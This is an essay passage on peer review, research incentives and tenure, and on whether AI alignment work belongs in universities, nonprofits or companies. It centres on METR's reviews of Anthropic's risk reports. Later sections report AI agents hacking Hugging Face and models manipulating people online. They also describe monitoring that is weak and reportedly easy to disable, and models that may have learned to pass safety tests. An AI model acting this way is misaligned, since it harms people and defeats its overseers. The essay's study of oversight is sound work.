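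This suggests a modest defence of peer review. It can filter out a lot of weak work, and researchers can submit good papers elsewhere if they are rejected. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, at least 427 later appeared in other venues. The defence is weaker for a paper that every committee would reject for the same mistaken reason. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree because both counted each paper's references, and still choose badly. They also note that some inconsistency may stop reviewers from always rejecting the same kind of work.

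Disagreement doesn't seem to have changed much as machine learning has grown. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large conference, to estimate that a second committee would have reached a different decision in 20–25% of cases between 2017 and 2025. There was no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold. The estimates come from a statistical model that somewhat overstated reviewers' consistency when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) finds that reviewers across 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

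Older studies from other fields also found problems with peer review. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an experiment in which journals received papers that they had already published. Only 3 of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine of the papers went through review again, and eight were rejected, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". In a 2017 conference experiment, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous people and institutions more than reviewers who couldn't. This puts outsiders at a disadvantage, but hiding the names is an easy remedy, and NeurIPS already does it.

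These results also bear on Šešelja's request for a panel. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer is, to opinions that other reviewers don't share. If those opinions were independent, averaging the scores of *k* reviewers would raise the shared part of the variation to *k*/(*k* + 1), which is half for one reviewer and three-quarters for three. The average scores of two NeurIPS committees should then have correlated at 0.75 or higher, but the correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Adding reviewers therefore seems to help less than this simple model implies.

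Expert review probably still helps, and it costs little compared with a large grant. A funder looking for long shots could ask several experts to review proposals, publish their reasons and back the project that only one of them loves.

### What freer funding and tenure do

Yudkowsky thinks that scientists would take on riskier and more useful projects if they had less reason to keep producing papers. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tested a similar idea in the life sciences. They studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appointed as investigators. According to Slate, they were appointed from 1993 to 1995. As *Incentives and Creativity* explains, the institute tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its investigators great freedom. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American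 government funder of medical research, used short review cycles and expected scientists to deliver what they had promised.

Howard Hughes picks exceptional people, so comparing the two groups directly would be unfair. The economists gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose records most resembled those of the Howard Hughes investigators. They then compared how each group's work changed over time, so that a constant difference in ability wouldn't distort the result. The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions.

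Selection could still explain part of this. If the Howard Hughes Medical Institute is good at spotting people who are about to make a breakthrough, those people would have pulled ahead anyway, and their earlier records wouldn't fully show their promise. The prestige of the appointment may also have brought better students and more citations. But the results fit Yudkowsky's view that incentives affect what scientists choose to study.

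They give less support to his case for leaving academia, because these investigators were academics whose funder loosened the incentives without setting up a separate institute. The funder also chose people with strong records, as Šešelja would recommend, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when researchers get the same freedom before they have proved themselves.

Tenure is another test, since it removes much of the pressure to publish. Tripodi, Wang, Jones and colleagues examined the careers of American professors in 15 disciplines. Their publication rates typically rose sharply in the years leading up to tenure and peaked just before they got it. According to Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, rates then stayed near the peak in 10 disciplines and fell in the other five, which include mathematics and sociology. Tripodi suggests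 that laboratory scientists keep publishing partly because they have teams and steady funding.

The professors also did more novel work after tenure, which the researchers measured by unusual combinations of earlier work. But in all 15 disciplines the professors produced fewer "hits", which Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* defines as papers among the 5% most cited in their field. The researchers compared people at the same career age who had received tenure in different years, which helps separate the effects of tenure from those of getting older.

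Yudkowsky would expect people to explore more once their jobs no longer depend on committees. The fall in hits is harder to interpret. Perhaps the pressure had been making professors do better work, or perhaps they stopped choosing topics that attract citations. Citation counts can't settle this, because the dispute is partly about whether they track good research. If an institute wants risky long-term work, giving researchers more freedom may well bring more novelty and fewer visible successes, so its donors need to be patient.

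### Whether scientists can change the rules

One reader of "Moloch's Toolbox" comments that if scientists only follow their incentives, Cecie can't easily explain why many of them organised against bad research practices on their own time, before any major funder stepped in. This reader thinks they did it because they believed in the ideals of science and were willing to follow others who did. Another reader adds that many people with secure careers could ignore bad incentives without losing much.

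In 2015, a large group of psychologists repeated 100 earlier studies and reported that fewer than half had held up. Their paper appeared in *Science*, one of the most prestigious journals, so Cecie is wrong that such journals never print replications. But a finding that much of a field might be unreliable is itself a discovery, and a scientist who carefully repeats one ordinary experiment may still be unable to publish it in a prestigious journal.

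Scientists have also ended an established journal's dominance. In 2001 forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning* resigned in support of a free online rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which Cortes and Lawrence now count among the top outlets in the field. The editors brought their reputations with them, so authors didn't have to risk publishing in an unknown journal. A fairly small group thus achieved roughly what the Visitor's pledges are meant to achieve, without any special system for coordinating the move.

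One success doesn't show how often this works, and machine-learning researchers were unusually well placed to move online. The new journal changed who could read the papers more than how reviewers judged them, and Cecie expects new standards to be harder to introduce.

In the comments on Aaronson's review, a reader complained that Yudkowsky sees how incentives might blind other people but never suspects that they blind him. Aaronson replied that many people see themselves as disinterested and everyone else as biased, and that the interesting ones are usually right about this in at least a few cases. Another reader found the complaint odd, since the whole book is about when to trust one's own reasoning. An outsider can't judge from this exchange which of Yudkowsky's ideas to believe, but some of them are easy to test.

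Two researchers tested Yudkowsky's idea of treating winter depression with very bright light. They credited the book with inspiring their trial and thanked him for helping them find funding. A journal accepted their paper with very minor changes, so in this case academic reviewers didn't block an unconventional idea. The bright lighting worked about as well as the light boxes already used for the condition, but not clearly better.

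Only six data points came from lighting of at least 2,000 lux, a level the book mentions. The average improvement seemed larger at those levels, but six data points are too few to show that more light works better. Yudkowsky was right that somebody ought to run the experiment, and his wife's recovery couldn't have shown how the two treatments compare.

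## Whether alignment research belongs in universities, nonprofits or companies

In 2017 Yudkowsky had to explain why MIRI might do better than universities. As of late 2026, a few companies own the strongest AI models and employ many of the people trying to make those models safe. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy when it assessed MIRI's papers in 2016, now runs Anthropic, one of these companies.

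A company can free its researchers from journals and tenure committees as thoroughly as MIRI did. But it has to sell products and keep up with competitors, so a researcher who joins one may face commercial incentives instead of academic ones.

### Amodei, Bengio and Cotra

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that a company can build AI responsibly, which he thinks pressures the rest of the industry to do the same. In his experience, this works far better if the company's models are among the most capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints Amodei's defence of the strategy, written in reply to the critic Nathan Calvin.

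Calvin had listed three things Anthropic had done that he thought a safety-minded company wouldn't do. It had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei replied with a list of choices that he said had required large sacrifices from the company, such as supporting California's AI safety law when that was politically risky and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. He called the computing deals ordinary business and said the company needed the flexibility it gained by dropping the promise.

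Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, accepts that Anthropic made real sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced it to make several of them. But a race to the top also needs competitors to follow, and Anthropic's sacrifices don't show that they do. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI has stopped supporting chip export controls, while Anthropic still supports them.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose academic research helped create deep learning, published an open letter titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (Bengio 2026). He addressed it to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He concedes that people inside the companies have vastly more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of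 releasing the next model.

He includes himself in the criticism. For years he played down colleagues' arguments that AI was dangerous, because he loved his work and wanted to continue it. When ChatGPT came out, he could no longer believe the danger was remote.

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design and doesn't scheme against people. It has no shareholders, which he thinks lets it proceed more carefully. Its main proposal, Scientist AI, would make honest predictions and not pursue goals in the world. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, he argues that developers could turn the same predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

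Universities don't have shareholders either, so this part of Bengio's argument supports them just as well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, adds a reason to want more scientists from outside the companies. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain than company employees from going faster, so she expects them to strike a different balance between safety and speed. She doesn't single out universities, but a tenured professor fits her description well, since neither an AI company nor a small circle of donors can easily end the professor's career.

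Universities also train people, including many of those Bengio is now asking to leave the companies. Researchers can sometimes get more freedom without leaving academia, as the Howard Hughes investigators did.

### What happens when a researcher leaves

Bengio's letter came a month after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time important staff who were staying publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. Coxon described people as almost resigned to the race and trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

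Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he describes former colleagues who are terrified of the systems they are building. One is his old manager, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% and still works at Anthropic. Benton says many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

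The effect of a safety researcher leaving a company for a nonprofit depends heavily on who replaces her. Suppose she does 10 units of useful safety work a year at the company and would do 5 at the nonprofit, because she would have less access and less computing power. If her replacement does 7, the company loses 3 units and the nonprofit gains 5, for a net gain of 2. If the replacement does only 3, the company loses 7 and the nonprofit gains 5, for a net loss of 2. Leaving is better only when she would do more at the nonprofit than the company would lose by replacing her.

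This calculation leaves out Bengio's main worry, which is that safety work inside a company may help the company go faster. If a researcher's work also makes dangerous models easier to release, she should count that against staying. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that others leave with her. If many careful people left together, the companies would run short of good replacements, but they might also find it harder to carry on as before.

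The companies are in a similar position to the researchers and hiring committees in "Moloch's Toolbox". Benton thinks competition pushes each company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. They might all prefer a slower race, but agreeing to restrain themselves together, the kind of joint move that the Visitor's world relies on, could currently expose them to antitrust lawsuits. Benton thinks the technical means of managing the pace can be built, but that political will and legal protection are missing.

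### Which work needs access to unreleased models

Agent foundations research required little more than mathematicians and time. LawZero needs computing power to build its own systems, but it doesn't obviously need a company's secrets. Someone outside a company is in a much weaker position to find out whether its newest model is safe.

Companies report how their models score on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra explains that outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on the tests. Someone who could watch the training would have a better chance of telling the difference. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic gives this as one reason for letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

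Recent incidents have made the gap more worrying. Benton mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. He fears that a company could lose control of its systems, or use AI to dramatically accelerate its own research, without the public finding out. He wants companies to report near misses as well as incidents, and to disclose how quickly their models are improving.

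Until recently, researchers who wanted to see unreleased models usually had to take a job at a company. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving the nonprofit METR the kind of access an employee has (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Dmytro Syzov reports in a Ukrainian news article (2026) that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. If this works, a nonprofit can have the access that is a company's main advantage without becoming part of the company.

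### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reviews show what an outside body can find and how much of that becomes public.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about models automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model at the time, was very low, but it based this on later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic had presented. METR objected that Anthropic had used a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it fully.

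This is much like the refereeing MIRI received in 2016, when an outside reader found gaps in a proof. In both cases, somebody competent needed a reason to read the work closely and the authors needed a reason to answer, but a journal wasn't necessary.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

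The verdict of "low risk" is much less reassuring than it sounds because it rests on the models' limits, and it won't hold as they become more capable.

The public couldn't check all of the reasoning. Anthropic's monitoring covers roughly half of the text that its AI agents process, and after automatic filtering, researchers read about 50 suspicious cases a week. According to the public version of the report, there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Anthropic left out the details to keep them out of search results and future models' training data. That is a good reason for secrecy, but some of the withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. A professor who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

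Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR says none of its conclusions changed before publication.

In November METR published a much deeper study of research automation, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had access to extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

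| Review | What METR used | Did it agree that risk was low? | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, research automation | The February report, some private material and METR's own tests | Yes | The report's evidence didn't support its conclusion |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal August report | Yes, as a best guess | The report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026, research automation | The private August report and extensive internal data | Yes | The models may have crossed a warning threshold |

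A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't allowed to discuss.

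So METR learned far more than it had in October, but readers could check less of it. They have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations, even to people who had seen it. Open Philanthropy asked for similar trust over its 2017 grant to MIRI, but METR signs its work and explains what is missing.

Anthropic has given up its veto under the new arrangement. According to Syzov, it can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data or the design of its models, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But for the November assessment, METR describes a much broader right to redact any non-public information. Outsiders can better judge the narrower terms once METR has published more work under them.

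Cotra wants evaluators to share as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would also expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly, and let companies copy one another's safety methods in detail. She admits such sharing won't always be possible. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but didn't include the code or prompts, though she thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she can.

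She also warns against treating this work as an audit. An auditor checks definite claims against accepted standards, but loss of control over AI has no accepted standards yet, and most of the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks investigators should form hypotheses and look for new ways to test them. This is ordinary science, and universities should be able to contribute a great deal to it if they can get the evidence.

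### Who pays, and what they want

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government inspector.

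Gyges also examines METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would be expensive to buy. Some of its other funding leads back to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded.

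Gyges suspects everyone involved expected this money to end up at METR, but concedes there is no proof. A referee would probably have asked for evidence or told Gyges to cut the claim. Gyges, Cotra, Benton and Mowshowitz all argued in newsletters, where an author can respond to events within days and nobody has to approve the text first. This speed is useful when models change every few months, but readers have to check the claims themselves.

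The complaint about authority is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The complaint about friendship is harder to assess. METR has criticised Anthropic sharply and in public, which would be surprising if it existed to flatter the company. But it has also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all three times. Those conclusions may have been right, and three agreements can't show whether METR would object to a wrong one.

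Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations, but acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. In September it announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this work. Together that averages at least $400 million a year, or 40 times METR's RAND grant. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want customers to trust the technology.

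Governments can also fund universities or nonprofits without wanting a product in return. Bengio reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work in October, about 28 times MIRI's expected spending for 2025. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026) adds that LawZero was preparing to expand to Berlin. An independent institute no longer has to depend on a few rich donors, as MIRI did, but it may have to please ministers, and $200 million is tiny compared with Anthropic's deals for computing power.

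### How long the work can go without results

LawZero's critics doubt that its design, Scientist AI, would be as safe in practice as Bengio believes. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replies that Scientist AI need not cost more than other systems and that his team could build it in stages. But he agrees that time is short, which is partly why he asks for more people in his letter.

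Universities usually tolerate long, uncertain research better than nonprofits or companies do. A tenured professor can work on a problem for ten years without making progress and still have a job, while the agent foundations team at MIRI, a nonprofit, had no such protection. A company can also fund long projects, but it has to make decisions about each new model within months, and its safety staff have to help.

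How much this patience is worth depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Suppose a long project would be worth 10 if researchers have ten years to finish it and nothing if they don't, while a short project is worth 3 either way. The long project has the higher expected value only if the chance of having ten years is above 30%. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any human could arrive within a couple of years. Someone who is nearly sure they will should prefer METR's kind of work to a new mathematical theory, even if the theory would be more valuable once finished.

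However, the chance of having ten years isn't fixed. Benton would count it as a win just to hold AI progress at today's pace, and he hopes outside checks will help make that politically possible. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. If nonprofits like METR can make longer delays possible, slow research at universities and LawZero becomes more worthwhile.
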